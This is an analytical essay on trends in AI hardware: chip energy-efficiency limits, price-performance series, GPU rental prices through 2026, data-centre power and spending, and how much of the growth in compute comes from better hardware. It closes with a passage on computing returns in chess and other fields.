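Ho and colleagues also estimated how efficient CMOS chips could ever become. They added the two main uses of energy in a 4-bit operation, switching the transistors and charging the wires between them. For switching, they started from Landauer's principle, which sets a minimum energy for erasing one bit of information, about 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules at room temperature. A reliable transistor probably needs at least ten times that, and an operation takes somewhere between 30 and 3,000 switches.

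Wires are the harder problem, because their capacitance per centimetre hardly changed between 2007 and 2022 and a modern chip contains kilometres of them. The energy needed to charge them rises with the square of the voltage, which Ho and colleagues think could fall to somewhere between 0.1 and 0.6 volts.

They drew random values from the plausible range of each quantity and got a central estimate of 4.7 × 10¹⁵ 4-bit operations per joule. Multiplying two numbers digit by digit takes 16 times as many steps when both are four times as long, so this corresponds to about 2.9 × 10¹⁴ 16-bit operations per joule. The H100 performs 1.4 × 10¹², which leaves room for a roughly 200-fold improvement. That estimate is uncertain by a factor of about five in either direction, so the true figure could easily be 40-fold or 1,000-fold. If efficiency doubles every 2.7 years, a 200-fold improvement would take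 until the early 2040s, a 40-fold one until the late 2030s and a 1,000-fold one until about 2050.

This estimate is probably optimistic for AI because it counts only the short wires inside the arithmetic unit. By the paper's figures, fetching a single 16-bit number from a chip's main memory takes as much energy as about 500 operations on such numbers. Chips reuse each number many times to spread that energy over more operations, but they can't avoid using it. On the other hand, the limit doesn't apply to other kinds of hardware, such as analog chips or reversible circuits that recover the energy of each switch.

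Other estimates of the remaining room for improvement differ enormously. Koomey and colleagues used the physicist Richard Feynman's 1985 calculation that computers could become 100 billion times as efficient. By their count, the industry had used up a factor of only 40,000, which left a factor of more than two million. Feynman's figure was a theoretical limit, however, and real chips also use energy to send signals through wires. At the other extreme, *Neuromorphic Computing for Low-Power Artificial Intelligence* (2026) puts the CMOS floor at around 100 femtojoules (10⁻¹³ joules) per operation. If that means 16-bit operations, the H100 is already within a factor of seven of the floor. The article cites Ho and colleagues for this number, but their central estimate works out at about 3.4 femtojoules, so their paper is weak support for a floor as high as 100.

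### More experiments at once, but no shorter chains

The growth rate of efficiency fell by 40% when its doubling time rose from 1.57 to 2.6 years. If AI research progressed in proportion to hardware efficiency, its growth should have slowed by 40% too. The slowdown is a poor test of this, however, because laboratories could buy more chips. Epoch AI attributes the AI advances of the decade before 2023 in large part to growth in training compute, and says better hardware performance played only a modest role.

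How chips improve also matters for research. Among the AI chips in the 2023 data, clock speed showed no significant change, while the number of cores doubled every 3.4 years. Extra cores speed up only work that can run in parallel.

Suppose a project consists of 20 experiments that each take one machine a week. The researchers plan five rounds of four experiments and need each round's results to design the next. One machine finishes in 20 weeks and four machines finish in five weeks, so up to this point speed is proportional to compute. Forty machines still take five weeks, because the rounds must happen in sequence (another case of Amdahl's law). Four machines with twice the clock speed would need only two and a half weeks, but clock speed has stopped improving.

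The researchers could split each experiment across several machines, and for large training runs they have to, but this works only up to a point. Training adjusts a model in a long series of steps, each starting from the result of the previous one. More chips can share the work within a step but can't begin the next step early. The chips also have to exchange data. Epoch AI found that the speed at which a chip can read its own memory doubled only about every four years, while its arithmetic speed doubled every 2.3 years.

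Alternatively, the researchers could run all 20 experiments in the first week. They would then have to design the last 16 without knowing the results of the first four, and some would test ideas that those results would have ruled out.

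## Price-performance: what a dollar of computing buys

The number of experiments a laboratory can run at once depends on how many chips it can afford, so price-performance is the hardware trend that matters most to many AI forecasts. Estimates of its doubling time range from just over a year to more than four years. Much of this spread comes from differences in what researchers counted.

### From the first computers to graphics chips

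The longest series comes from Nordhaus, the economist whose data Koomey and colleagues used. In papers from 2001 and 2007, he estimated the cost of a unit of calculation in each era. *Twenty-first century progress in computing* (Coyle and Hampton, 2023) explains his method. He took the number of instructions a machine carries out per second, adjusted for the kind of instruction, and converted everything to 32-bit numbers. He then calculated the hourly cost of owning the machine, assuming 10% real interest, 10% depreciation a year and 2,000 hours of use.

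On those assumptions, owning a computer costs about 20% of its purchase price per year, so a $1,000 machine costs ten cents per hour of use. An AI laboratory runs its chips more than four times as many hours, so each hour costs it much less. But the assumptions are the same for every year, so they don't affect the trend. Nordhaus's 2001 figures imply that price-performance doubled every 1.6 years.

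Coyle and Hampton extended the series to 2022 for general-purpose processors, using test programs based on real applications. After about 2005, the time a processor needed for a single task fell more slowly. The number of tasks it could complete in a given time kept growing at the old rate until about 2015, because chips had more cores. After accounting for graphics chips and cloud computing, they concluded that the decline in the cost of computing had slowed only since the mid-2010s. They chose 2005 and 2015 in advance as the years in which the trend line could bend, so their result doesn't date the slowdown precisely.

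Grace (2017), writing for the forecasting project AI Impacts, had already suspected a slowdown. For a couple of decades, computing had become ten times cheaper about every four years, but on recent measures this was taking about twelve. That means the computing a dollar buys was doubling every 3.6 years instead of every 1.2. Grace used theoretical speeds of graphics chips listed on Wikipedia and benchmark results collected by the company PassMark, and warned that the data were poor. Errors that hardly matter over many decades can hide all the progress of a few years. The recent prices were also often lower than the older trends predicted, despite the apparent slowdown, which suggests that the old and new measures were not comparable.

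Epoch AI then assembled a much larger dataset of graphics processing units (GPUs), the chips on which laboratories train most of their AI models. It merged two existing collections, removed duplicates and dropped GPUs from before 2006, which were not yet suitable for general-purpose computing. This left 470 GPU models released between 2006 and 2021. Their 32-bit performance per dollar doubled every 2.46 years, with a 95% confidence interval of 2.24 to 2.72 years.

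Performance per dollar doubled every 2.07 years among the 26 chip models in the dataset that researchers had used for well-known AI systems. This doesn't show that AI chips improved faster, because the difference was not statistically significant. Laboratories had also moved from middling chips to some of the best available, which would shorten the doubling time even if all chips improved at the same rate. The doubling time was 2.95 years for the chips that offered the most performance per dollar in each month.

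The latest series, from Epoch AI, weights chips by what buyers spent on them. For each quarter from early 2023 to late 2025, it divides the combined performance of all AI chips sold by their combined price. Price-performance grew by 49% a year (90% interval 36% to 66%), doubling every 1.7 years.

| Source | What the series counts | Period | Doubling time in years | Gain per decade at that rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
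| Nordhaus | Computers, standardised operations | To 2001 | 1.6 | 76-fold |
| Grace | Older trend | About two decades before the slowdown | 1.2 | 316-fold |
| Grace | GPUs and benchmark results | Years before 2017 | 3.6 | 7-fold |
| Epoch AI | 470 GPU models | 2006–2021 | 2.46 | 17-fold |
| Epoch AI | GPUs used in AI research | 2006–2021 | 2.07 | 28-fold |
| Epoch AI | Best value in each month | 2006–2021 | 2.95 | 10-fold |
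| Epoch AI | AI chips, weighted by spending | 2023–2025 | 1.7 | 54-fold |

### Why the answers differ

The series of 470 GPUs counts every model once, regardless of sales. The series weighted by spending gives popular chips more weight, so its average can change even if no chip gets better or cheaper. For example, because of American export rules, Nvidia sold Chinese customers a weakened chip, the H20, which offered about a third as much performance per dollar as the H100. The H20 accounted for about a tenth of spending in the second quarter of 2024, and without it the average would have been roughly 8% higher. The unweighted series is better for studying chip technology, while the weighted series is closer to what AI companies got for their money.

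Estimates also vary with number precision. A 2019 AI Impacts study found that GPU performance per dollar doubled every 4.4 years for 32-bit arithmetic, every 3.0 years for 16-bit arithmetic and every 1.8 years for combined 16-bit multiply-and-add operations. Epoch AI suspects that the last figure is unreliable because it comes from only nine chips. In Epoch's own data, 16-bit performance per dollar doubled every 2.3 years, not significantly faster than 32-bit.

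For the newer series, Epoch multiplies a chip's operations per second by the number of bits in each operation. An 8-bit operation therefore counts half as much as a 16-bit one, and doing twice as many operations on numbers half as long doesn't count as an improvement. A chip that does this is twice as useful to a laboratory whose models work equally well with the shorter numbers, but the 49% figure leaves out this kind of gain.

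The GPU figures are also for peak performance. According to an article in the magazine Asterisk, peak arithmetic speed rose 90,000-fold in 20 years, while the speed at which processors can read ordinary memory rose only 30-fold. If a new chip has twice the peak performance per dollar but spends more time waiting for data, so that it reaches 45% of its peak where the old chip reached 60%, the laboratory gets 1.5 times as much computing for its money.

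Most AI chips have no list price, so Epoch estimates what buyers paid from reported deals and executives' statements. For the chips that Google and Amazon design for themselves, it uses what they pay their manufacturing partners. By these estimates, Google's TPU v6e offered 2.5 times as much performance per dollar in late 2025 as Nvidia's GB300. But the GB300's price includes Nvidia's high profit margin, so the comparison exaggerates Google's technical lead.

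From 2023 to 2025, the cost of using the same chip, the H100, fell much more for renters than for buyers. Epoch puts its purchase price at $30,000 in 2023 and $26,000 in 2025, so a buyer got 15% more computing per dollar, before adjusting for inflation. The rent for a one-year contract fell from about $3.05 an hour in early 2023 to $1.70 in October 2025, so a renter got 79% more. The rents are midpoints of price ranges in *GPU Spot-Contract Composite Index methodology* by SemiAnalysis, a research firm that covers the chip industry. Rents fell faster because more cloud companies were competing for customers and people expected newer chips to make the H100 obsolete.

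### Where the trend breaks

Moore's original observation was about cost as well as size, since he counted components on the most economical chip. Asterisk reproduces an estimate by the consultancy International Business Strategies that the cost per transistor stopped falling in 2011, with the 28-nanometre generation of chips. By its estimate, the cost has risen since, and at 3 nanometres it was back to roughly its 2005 level. This is a single firm's estimate, but it suggests a serious break from the earlier trend, since manufacturers could still fit more transistors on a chip without making each one cheaper.

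Performance per dollar kept growing anyway. Epoch's series of 470 GPUs covers fifteen years, about ten of them after the break in 2011, and the doubling time for the whole period was still under two and a half years. Designers got more calculation out of each transistor, partly through the specialised circuits that also improved energy efficiency. AI chips also sell for far more than they cost to make, so a rise in manufacturing cost needn't raise their price by the same percentage.

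In the recent series, performance per dollar grew by only 6% a year from 2023 to mid-2024, while buyers were spending most of their money on the H100, whose price barely changed. Nvidia then introduced its Blackwell generation (the B200, B300 and related chips), whose first version had nearly twice the performance per dollar. Blackwell's share of spending rose from about a fifth at the end of 2024 to about four-fifths a year later, and average performance per dollar roughly doubled each year.

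The figure of 49% is therefore an average over a plateau and a steep climb. Growth calculated from the first and last quarters alone is only about 40% a year. The twelve quarters include only one change of hardware generation, so the confidence interval can't account for how often such changes will come or how large they will be. Extrapolating 49% a year to a 54-fold gain per decade would be risky.

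The plateau is also hard to reconcile with the idea that the rate of AI progress is proportional to growth in price-performance. Measured in doublings per year, growth of 100% a year is about twelve times as fast as growth of 6%. AI progress did not become twelve times as fast when Blackwell arrived, and it had not almost stopped before then. Companies had kept adding compute during the plateau by spending more, so price-performance is the wrong measure of hardware growth to use in the rule.

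### Rents, memory and servers in 2026

The price of renting an H100 on a one-year contract rose 38%, from $1.70 an hour in October 2025 to $2.35 in March 2026, according to SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* (2026). Before late 2025, most people in the industry had expected rental prices to keep falling. SemiAnalysis surveys more than 100 providers and customers each month and checks their answers against actual transactions. It also sells price data and arranges some rentals, so it has a commercial interest in this market.

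The rise brought the H100's rental price back to its spring 2024 level, still well below that of 2023. Availability changed even more. Cloud providers had no H100s left to rent without a contract, and customers had already booked all new capacity due before August or September.

SemiAnalysis describes two causes. Demand jumped as more companies used AI agents to write software and as image and video generation spread. Memory also became extremely expensive. In the first quarter of 2026, contract prices for two common kinds of memory were about four and five times as high as a year earlier. Server makers raised their prices by more than the extra cost of the memory, and some cloud companies responded by delaying or dropping new data centres, which reduced the number of servers available to rent.

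Other measures show that rents continued to climb until the autumn, though by very different amounts. In October, Asianet Newsable's *NVDA Stock Ticks Higher Overnight* reported figures that the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz had published from the data firm Ornn. Since January, rents had risen by 35% for the H100, 120% for the B200 and 160% for the H200, a version of the H100 with more memory. Even the six-year-old A100 had become more expensive. Andreessen Horowitz invests in AI companies and has reasons to publicise strong demand, but other data also show rents rising. Figures from the startup Liquid Compute, which appear in The Business Times' *Asia data centres sound out US clients to replace China demand*, show the B300's rent rising by 70%, from $4.55 an hour in November 2025 to $7.72 at the end of October 2026.

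Advertised prices can overstate what computing costs. EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026) gives a mid-October median of $3.53 an hour for advertised H100 rents, 29% more than customers were paying. At Epoch's rate of progress, price-performance takes almost eight months to improve by that much.

The market weakened in November. The United States restricted exports of advanced chips to four countries in South-east Asia and announced a clampdown on data centres that serve Chinese firms. Asian cloud companies that had counted on Chinese customers offered their spare capacity to American ones, and the B300's rent fell by 7% to $7.19. The Information's *Nvidia Chip Demand Tested by Unsold Servers, Falling Rental Rates* described a sudden oversupply. SpaceX cut its hourly rate for small clusters of Blackwell chips from about $15 to between $10 and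 $12, according to Sen's *Elon Musk's SpaceX Slashes Nvidia Blackwell GPU Rental Rates*. This was still well above Liquid Compute's average for the B300, so Blackwell chips had no single market price.

By early December the evidence was mixed, but rents had probably stopped rising, though the earlier increases had not reversed. Brokers reported that rents on multi-year contracts had dropped sharply and that some AI companies were subletting computing power they didn't need. But three rental indices had stayed fairly stable, according to a TechCrunch report relayed by the Taiwanese news site 聯合新聞網 in *周末鬼故事多一則？*. These indices mostly cover specialised cloud companies, not the giants that account for most of the demand. In India, rents were still 20% to 70% higher than a year earlier, according to Mint's *Indian AI startups face margin squeeze*.

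Server prices were still rising in November, when the Emirati newspaper Al Bayan reported in *ارتفاع كبير في أسعار خوادم الذكاء الاصطناعي* that Dell, Lenovo and other manufacturers were charging more for AI servers than they had agreed with customers months before. Its unnamed sources put the increases at 25% to 30%, and in some cases 45%. Ordinary servers, where memory makes up much of the cost, had at least tripled in price. Buyers accepted the increases because they needed the machines.

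If price-performance otherwise improves by 49% a year, a 30% price increase cancels about eight months of progress, and a 45% increase cancels about eleven. Epoch's series ends before these increases. It would have missed part of them anyway, because it excludes the price of the rest of the server and records only one price for each chip model except the H100.

### Better chips and dearer computing

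Computing can become more expensive even as chips improve. Suppose a new chip does twice as much work as the old one and costs 1.5 times as much, so price-performance improves by a third. If a shortage then raises all chip prices by 40%, the new chip costs 2.1 times what the old one used to cost. A dollar then buys about 5% less computing than before the new chip came out.

Export controls provide an unusually clear example because buyers inside and outside China pay different prices for identical hardware. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia cracks down on overseas cloud AI GPU rentals for China* reports that a B300 system sells for about $600,000 internationally and that one sold for $2.8 million in China. The Chinese buyer got less than a quarter as much computing per dollar. If price-performance improves by 49% a year, making up that difference would take almost four years.

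The price of using a model can also move in the opposite direction from the price of the chips it runs on, as happened in 2026 (Phillips, 2026, *AI prices are soaring and crashing at the same time*).

The higher price reduces the number of experiments that a laboratory can run on rented machines. Suppose a laboratory has a yearly budget of $1.7 million for experiments that each take 1,000 hours on a single H100. At $1.70 an hour, it can run 1,000 experiments. If the rent rises by 40% to $2.38, it can run only 714, so its experimental compute falls by 29%. It would need another $680,000 a year to run all 1,000.

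The effect of a one-off 40% price rise on research depends on λ in the equation for producing ideas. If λ = 1 and the budget stays the same, research slows by 29%, and a ten-year programme takes fourteen years. If λ = 0.5, research slows by about 15%, and the programme takes 11.8 years. If the laboratory's experimental compute would have doubled every year anyway, the price rise sets it back by only about six months, and the programme takes about ten and a half years for either value of λ.

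The increase would affect many laboratories later, or not at all. The largest laboratories rent most of their machines on four- or five-year contracts, so they pay a higher market price only when they renew or need more capacity. A laboratory that owns its chips pays no rent, but it can't sell the hours it uses for experiments to customers. When rents rise, it could sell those hours for more, so it has more reason to move chips from research to paying work.

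A higher rent does not reduce the number of chips that exist. If one laboratory can afford only 714 experiments, someone else is using the remaining 286,000 hours. Total AI research slows only if the new user does something other than research, or if the shortage also keeps new machines from being built. SpaceX, for instance, rents chips to Anthropic and Google, which compete with Elon Musk's chatbot Grok. Musk has reportedly told his engineers to prioritize revenue per GPU over benchmark results.

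## Data-centre output: more computing from efficiency, then from more power and money

Rents affect who uses existing chips, but the total amount of computing depends on how many chips data centres hold and how much work each chip does. In the 2010s, data centres raised their output several times over while using hardly any more electricity. They now raise it mostly by installing more chips, which takes more power and much more money.

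### Six times the output on almost the same electricity

In early 2020, no agency compiled official national or global statistics on data centres' electricity use, so researchers had to model it, according to the Aspen Global Change Institute's *March 2020 Research Review*. In *Recalibrating global data center energy-use estimates*, Masanet, Shehabi and colleagues (2020) built a bottom-up model. They estimated how many servers, storage drives and network devices were in use, multiplied each number by the electricity such a device uses, and added the electricity for cooling and other overheads.

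They measured output in compute instances, a unit defined by the network equipment maker Cisco. A compute instance is a virtual machine, a program that behaves like a separate computer, so one physical server can do the work of many. Instances are a rough measure because they don't stand for a fixed number of calculations. One may run a busy database while another hosts a little-used website.

In *Our article on changes in data center electricity use* (2020), Koomey summarises a study he co-wrote. Data centres ran 6.5 times as many instances in 2018 as in 2010, but their electricity use rose by only 6%, from 194 to 205 billion kilowatt-hours, about 1% of the world's electricity. The number of instances per kilowatt-hour therefore doubled every three years, and the electricity used per instance fell by about 20% a year. Berkeley Lab's *Data Centers Successful in Energy Efficiency Measures*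 puts recent efficiency gains in sectors such as aviation at about a tenth of that rate.

Most of the gain came from running more work on each server. Data centres had only 30% more physical servers in 2018 than in 2010, but each server hosted five times as many instances. Many companies had given each application its own server. These servers were idle most of the time but still drew a large share of their full power. Virtual machines let companies run several applications on one server and switch off the servers they no longer needed. By 2018, a typical server also used a quarter as much energy per computation as in 2010.

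Data centres also used less energy on overhead such as cooling. According to Data Center Knowledge, a trade publication, the computing equipment used 92 TWh in 2010 and 130 TWh in 2018. Subtracting these figures from the totals leaves 102 TWh of overhead in 2010 and 75 TWh in 2018, so the drop in overhead offset about 70% of the equipment's extra consumption. Power usage effectiveness, the total energy divided by the energy that reaches the equipment, fell from 2.1 to 1.6.

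Both improvements coincided with a move to large sites, which have more efficient cooling and keep their servers busier. In 2010 traditional data centres, mostly small and serving a single company, hosted 79% of all instances. By 2018 cloud data centres hosted 89%.

A company can make most of these savings only once, such as by moving the work of ten underused servers onto two. Only 11% of instances were still outside the cloud in 2018, and power usage effectiveness can't fall below 1. If data centres had eliminated all overhead that year, they would have cut their electricity use by 37%. At the old rate of growth in instances, that would have offset less than two years of extra demand.

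Masanet and colleagues thought further efficiency gains could absorb one more doubling of demand, if governments and the industry kept pushing for them. At the earlier pace, compute instances would have doubled again by about 2021.

### Electricity use begins to climb

Electricity use by American data centres had already begun to rise by then. In a 2024 report, Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory estimated that they used 58 TWh in 2014 and 76 TWh in 2018. Their use then grew by an average of 18% a year, reaching 176 TWh, or 4.4% of the country's electricity, in 2023. Masanet, Shehabi and Koomey co-wrote the report, so the change does not come from a rival team with a more pessimistic method.

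AI explains only part of the increase. The report estimates that GPU servers for AI used less than 2 TWh in 2017 and more than 40 TWh in 2023, excluding cooling. That is about 40% of the rise in total use since 2018. Ordinary computing also grew, and data centres had fewer idle servers left to switch off.

The International Energy Agency (IEA) estimates that data centres worldwide used 415 TWh of electricity in 2024 and 485 TWh in 2025. The 2024 figure is about twice Masanet and colleagues' total for 2018, although differences in method may account for some of the gap. The increase from 2024 to 2025 is safer to use because both figures come from the IEA. Consumption rose 17% in that one year, almost three times the percentage increase that Masanet and colleagues found over eight years.

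Those extra 70 TWh correspond to an average load of 8 gigawatts (GW). Efficiency was still improving, but demand was now growing much faster, and AI was an increasingly important reason.

### How fast AI capacity is growing

Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* converts different AI chips into H100-equivalents by dividing the number of 8-bit operations each chip can perform per second by the H100's figure. By early 2026, according to *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer*, companies had bought AI chips equivalent to more than 15 million H100s. At full load, the chips alone would draw over 10 GW, and data centres need roughly twice as much power once servers, networks and cooling are included.

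Epoch AI estimated in January 2026 that global AI computing capacity had grown 3.3-fold a year since 2022, doubling every seven months. The 90% interval runs from 2.7-fold to 4.1-fold. The estimate relies on financial reports, companies' statements and analysts' figures, because chip makers rarely disclose how many chips they sell. It counts all delivered chips, some of which may go unused for months until a data centre is ready for them.

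Growth has slowed since the boom that followed ChatGPT. Epoch AI finds that the computing power added each quarter rose about sixfold in 2023 but has grown only 2.5-fold a year since 2024. Signs of a further slowdown are not statistically significant and may reflect a lull before Nvidia's next generation of chips, Rubin. Epoch AI also finds that the total installed computing power of Nvidia's chips has grown 2.3-fold a year since 2019.

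The installed total lags behind such changes because it includes everything companies bought in earlier years. In 2025 they installed 2.7 times as much new computing power as in 2024, while the total tripled, according to Epoch AI. These figures imply that if additions grow 2.5-fold in 2026, the total will grow about 2.7-fold, and that its annual growth will then approach 2.5-fold if additions keep growing at that rate. According to Epoch AI's *AI chips*, capacity rose by a similar amount, 2.6-fold, in the year to November 2026.

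In *Trends in AI Supercomputers*, Pilz and colleagues (2025) studied individual machines. They define an AI supercomputer as a large group of AI chips that can work on one task, such as training a model. Their dataset covers only 10% to 20% of existing capacity, but it includes the cost and power needs of each system. The performance of the leading machines grew 2.5-fold a year, because both the number of chips and the speed of each chip grew 1.6-fold a year. Systems with more than 10,000 chips were rare in 2019, but xAI's Colossus later had 200,000.

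The faster chips were also more expensive and used more electricity. Total hardware costs grew 1.9-fold a year and power needs 2.0-fold, both faster than the number of chips. This implies that cost per chip rose by about 19% a year and power per chip by 25%. Growth in speed per chip therefore overstates the contribution of hardware progress.

### How much comes from better hardware

If capacity grows 3.3-fold a year and price-performance 1.49-fold, spending must grow 2.2-fold, because 1.49 × 2.2 is about 3.3. Logarithms turn this product into a sum, so that each factor has a share:

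ln 1.49 / ln 3.3 = 0.40 / 1.19 = 0.33

Better hardware accounts for about a third of the growth and higher spending for the other two-thirds.

This is only a rough guide. Installed capacity builds up over years, while the price-performance figure describes the chips companies bought in each quarter. This mismatch matters less here because Epoch fitted its 3.3-fold trend to quarterly sales. But the capacity series starts a year earlier than the price-performance series, and the two count lower-precision numbers differently. Across the 90% interval for price-performance alone, the hardware share ranges from 26% to 42%.

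Other data give similar results. The table splits the growth in each series the same way. For series with only power figures, "better hardware" means more computing per watt instead of more computing per dollar.

| Series | Computing, growth per year | Money or power, growth per year | Share from better hardware |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI chips sold, since 2022 | 3.3-fold | Spending, 2.2-fold (implied) | 33% |
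| AI chips sold, since 2024 | 2.5-fold | Spending, 1.7-fold (implied) | 44% |
| Leading AI supercomputers | 2.5-fold | Hardware cost, 1.9-fold | 30% |
| Leading AI supercomputers | 2.5-fold | Power, 2.0-fold | 24% |
| Largest single data centre, since 2024 | 3.3-fold | Power, 2.3-fold | 30% |
| OpenAI's data centres, 2024 and 2025 | 4-fold | Power, 3-fold | 21% |

The row for the largest data centre combines two findings. Epoch AI reports that the record for computing capacity at one site has doubled every seven months since August 2024, and its *AI data centers* reports that the record for power has doubled every ten months. The OpenAI row is weaker evidence because Epoch derived the company's computing power from its electricity capacity and an assumed gain in efficiency. Even so, hardware's share is less than half in every row.

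Hardware's share of the growth averaged one-third but varied widely from year to year. Epoch's sales table gives both the computing power and the estimated cost of the chips sold in each quarter, so comparing these figures doesn't mix stocks with flows. Between the first quarters of 2023 and 2024, the computing power of the Nvidia and Google chips sold rose 5.9-fold and their cost rose 5.3-fold, so higher spending accounted for about 94% of the growth. Hardware's share was much larger in 2025, the year of Nvidia's Blackwell chips, perhaps more than half.

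The 49% rate looks more solid over a longer period than it does in a series with only one change of chip generation. Epoch AI compares Nvidia's P100 from 2016 with its GB300 from 2025, which costs about 5.5 times as much but delivers roughly 200 times the performance. That makes the GB300 about 37 times as cost-effective, an average gain of 49% a year over nine years, though the comparison covers only two chips.

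The split between price-performance and spending matters a great deal for a forecaster who expects research to speed up in proportion to hardware. If price-performance improved twice as fast, growing 2.2-fold a year, and spending kept growing as before, capacity would grow 4.9-fold a year instead of 3.3-fold. Measured in doublings per year, laboratories' compute would grow only a third faster, before any losses in turning compute into research. If hardware progress stopped completely, capacity would still grow 2.2-fold a year as long as spending kept growing at that rate.

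The two factors affect each other. Better chips make it worthwhile to buy more of them, and chip makers pay for research out of their sales. If spending levelled off, their research budgets probably would too. Since each doubling of chip density has taken more research than the last, price-performance might then improve more slowly.

### What could end the growth before 2030

If AI data centres needed about 20 GW at the end of 2025 and that figure continued to double every year, they would need 640 GW at the end of 2030, more than the average of roughly 500 GW of electricity that the United States uses for all purposes. In 2025 the IEA expected all the world's data centres to use about 945 TWh in 2030, an average of 108 GW. Either the power needs of AI will grow much more slowly than they have, or the IEA's forecast is far too low.

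Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, has estimated that a gigawatt of data-centre capacity can cost as much as $50 billion, according to The Information. At that price, going from 20 to 40 GW costs $1 trillion, and each further doubling costs twice as much as the last. The final doubling, in 2030, would cost $16 trillion, about a seventh of the world economy's current annual output. Investors seem very unlikely to pay that much unless AI has made the economy much larger by then. More efficient chips don't change these costs, because they are calculated from the growth in power.

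Electricity could become the bottleneck well before 2030. William Dally of Nvidia told a workshop in late 2024 that companies would build AI data centres wherever power generation could expand quickly. He thought this expansion was harder in the United States than in some other countries. *Implications of Artificial Intelligence–Related Data Center Electricity Use and Emissions* (2025), the National Academies' record of the workshop, also includes his view that the gains from shorter numbers and more complex instructions were "largely mined out". If he is right, each increase in computing will take more additional power than it used to.

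Even where there is enough generation, a site needs a grid connection. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) describes large power connections, permits and completed grid studies as scarce assets that only some developers hold. Anthropic therefore uses five sites from several developers instead of waiting for one company to build everything. So far this approach has worked across the industry. Epoch finds that developers turn empty land into a running AI data centre in under two years, and in September 2026 the record for power at a single site was still doubling every ten months.

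Chips are also in short supply. An AI chip needs high-bandwidth memory, which consists of stacks of memory chips beside the processor, and advanced packaging, a manufacturing step which joins the memory to the processor. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* identified memory and packaging as the bottlenecks of chip production in 2025. The memory shortage of 2026 suggests that the problem persisted. But suppliers can build more plants in a few years, so these shortages are more likely to cause delays than to set a lasting limit.

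Opinions differ most about finance. The Information, reporting on a panel of executives from the cloud companies Nebius, CoreWeave and Lambda, described capital as the primary bottleneck. These companies depend on raising money to buy chips, so they know the difficulty well but also have an interest in attracting lenders. Even the richest firms face this pressure, according to Epoch's data. In June 2026, Epoch projected that the capital spending of Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle would overtake their operating cash flow in the third quarter. Beyond that point, a company has to borrow, sell shares or use its savings to keep expanding.

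Epoch nevertheless argues that finance is unlikely to be the limit in the near term, and its main evidence is Anthropic. In November 2025, when the company's annualised revenue was below $9 billion, it announced plans to invest $50 billion in American data centres. Investors have since committed nearly that much in loans, with about $34.5 billion for more than 1 GW of Google's AI chips and $15.2 billion for buildings with room for 1.43 GW of equipment. The deals were largely in place before Anthropic's revenue jumped to more than $47 billion a year by May 2026.

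The terms of the loans show how far the lenders trusted Anthropic. Broadcom, which helps Google make the chips, promised to cover most of the losses on $30 billion of the debt if Anthropic stopped paying. Investors asked for 5.75% interest on most of that $30 billion. They asked for 8.5% on the remaining $4.5 billion, which had no such promise and would be repaid only after the rest. Google gave similar support for the buildings. These deals are good evidence that lenders will finance an AI company when a large supplier shares the risk. They are weaker evidence on whether the arrangement can double in size every year, because the suppliers can guarantee only so much debt.

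There are other signs that growth will continue for some time. According to Epoch, the computing power of the Google chips Broadcom delivered doubled between the second and third quarters of 2026, to 2 million H100-equivalents. That is about an eighth of all the AI computing power bought worldwide by the start of the year. The loan for Anthropic's chips is the first in a programme that Broadcom and the investment firms Apollo and Blackstone hope will finance more than 20 GW by 2028, about as much power as all AI data centres needed at the end of 2025.

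The leading laboratories are also growing faster than the industry. In November 2026, Epoch AI's *Our latest work* estimated that Anthropic's compute spending was growing fourfold a year and OpenAI's threefold. Anthropic's spending rose from $433 million in all of 2023 to nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone. Even if the world's total computing grew more slowly, these companies could keep expanding for a while by taking a larger share, though that share cannot rise indefinitely.

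On this evidence, capacity will probably keep growing quickly through 2027 and perhaps 2028, but it is unlikely to grow 3.3-fold a year until 2030. Cunningham and colleagues also name power, capital and the growth of the wider economy as possible constraints on compute. All three would limit the two-thirds of the growth that comes from spending.

If spending stopped growing, growth in total installed computing capacity would slow only gradually. Suppose companies had kept their spending at its 2025 level while price-performance continued to improve by 49% a year. Epoch's figures for 2024 and 2025 imply that, ignoring worn-out chips, total capacity would still have doubled in 2026. It would then have grown by 74% in 2027 and 63% in 2028, with growth eventually slowing to 49% a year. At that rate, capacity would have doubled about a third as often as it did before spending levelled off.

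## Chess, Go, weather, protein folding and oil: what more computing bought

If computing capacity grows more slowly, the loss depends on what the extra computing would have achieved. Several fields have used ever larger computers for decades and kept records of their results. Most of these records show how well a program performs on a bigger machine, not how fast research moves. But the longest records cover 60 years, far more than any from today's AI laboratories.

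### Five fields and one regression

Thompson, Ge and Manso (2022), in *The Importance of (Exponentially More) Computing Power*, compared performance with computing power in five fields.

They measured performance in chess and Go with Elo ratings, which are calculated from game results and give a player with a 400-point lead odds of ten to one. For weather, they used the average error in temperature forecasts by the American weather agency NOAA. For protein folding, which means predicting a protein's shape from its chain of amino acids, they used scores from CASP, a regular contest that rates each prediction from 0 to 100. For oil, they used the success rate of BP's exploratory offshore wells.

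Computing power was measured as positions examined per second in chess, total operations in protein folding, and FLOP/s in the other fields. For weather and oil, the figure covers all the organisation's computers, not just the capacity used for the forecasts or surveys.

They then fitted the same equation to each field:

performance = a + b × log₁₀(computing power)

The coefficient b is the gain from each tenfold increase in computing power.

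| Field | Data points | Gain per tenfold increase | Variation explained | Gain per tenfold increase, from changes between data points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | 31 | 242 Elo points | 88% | 93 |
| Go | 104 | 246 Elo points | 49% | 209 |
| Weather, 3 days ahead | 22 | 0.33 °F less error | 94% | 0.21 |
| Protein folding | 5 | 6.7 points | 87% | 7.5 |
| Oil wells (BP) | 33 | 43 percentage points | 85% | 22 |

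In each field, each equal step in performance required multiplying computing power by the same factor, so steady progress needed exponential growth in computing. The error in NOAA's forecasts three days ahead fell from 5.8 °F in 1972 to 3.0 °F in 2017, while the agency's computing capacity grew by about 50% a year.

In chess, the number of possible positions multiplies with every move. If each player has ten options per turn, looking four turns ahead means checking 10,000 positions and looking six ahead means checking a million, so a hundred times as much computing lets a program look two turns further ahead. Weather models divide the atmosphere into boxes, and halving the boxes' length, width and height produces eight times as many.

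### A one-off doubling and faster growth

On the chess line, each doubling of computing power adds 73 points (242 × log₁₀ 2), whether the program is weak or strong, so ratings don't rise in proportion to computing power. A gain of 73 points is enough to score about 60% against the old version.

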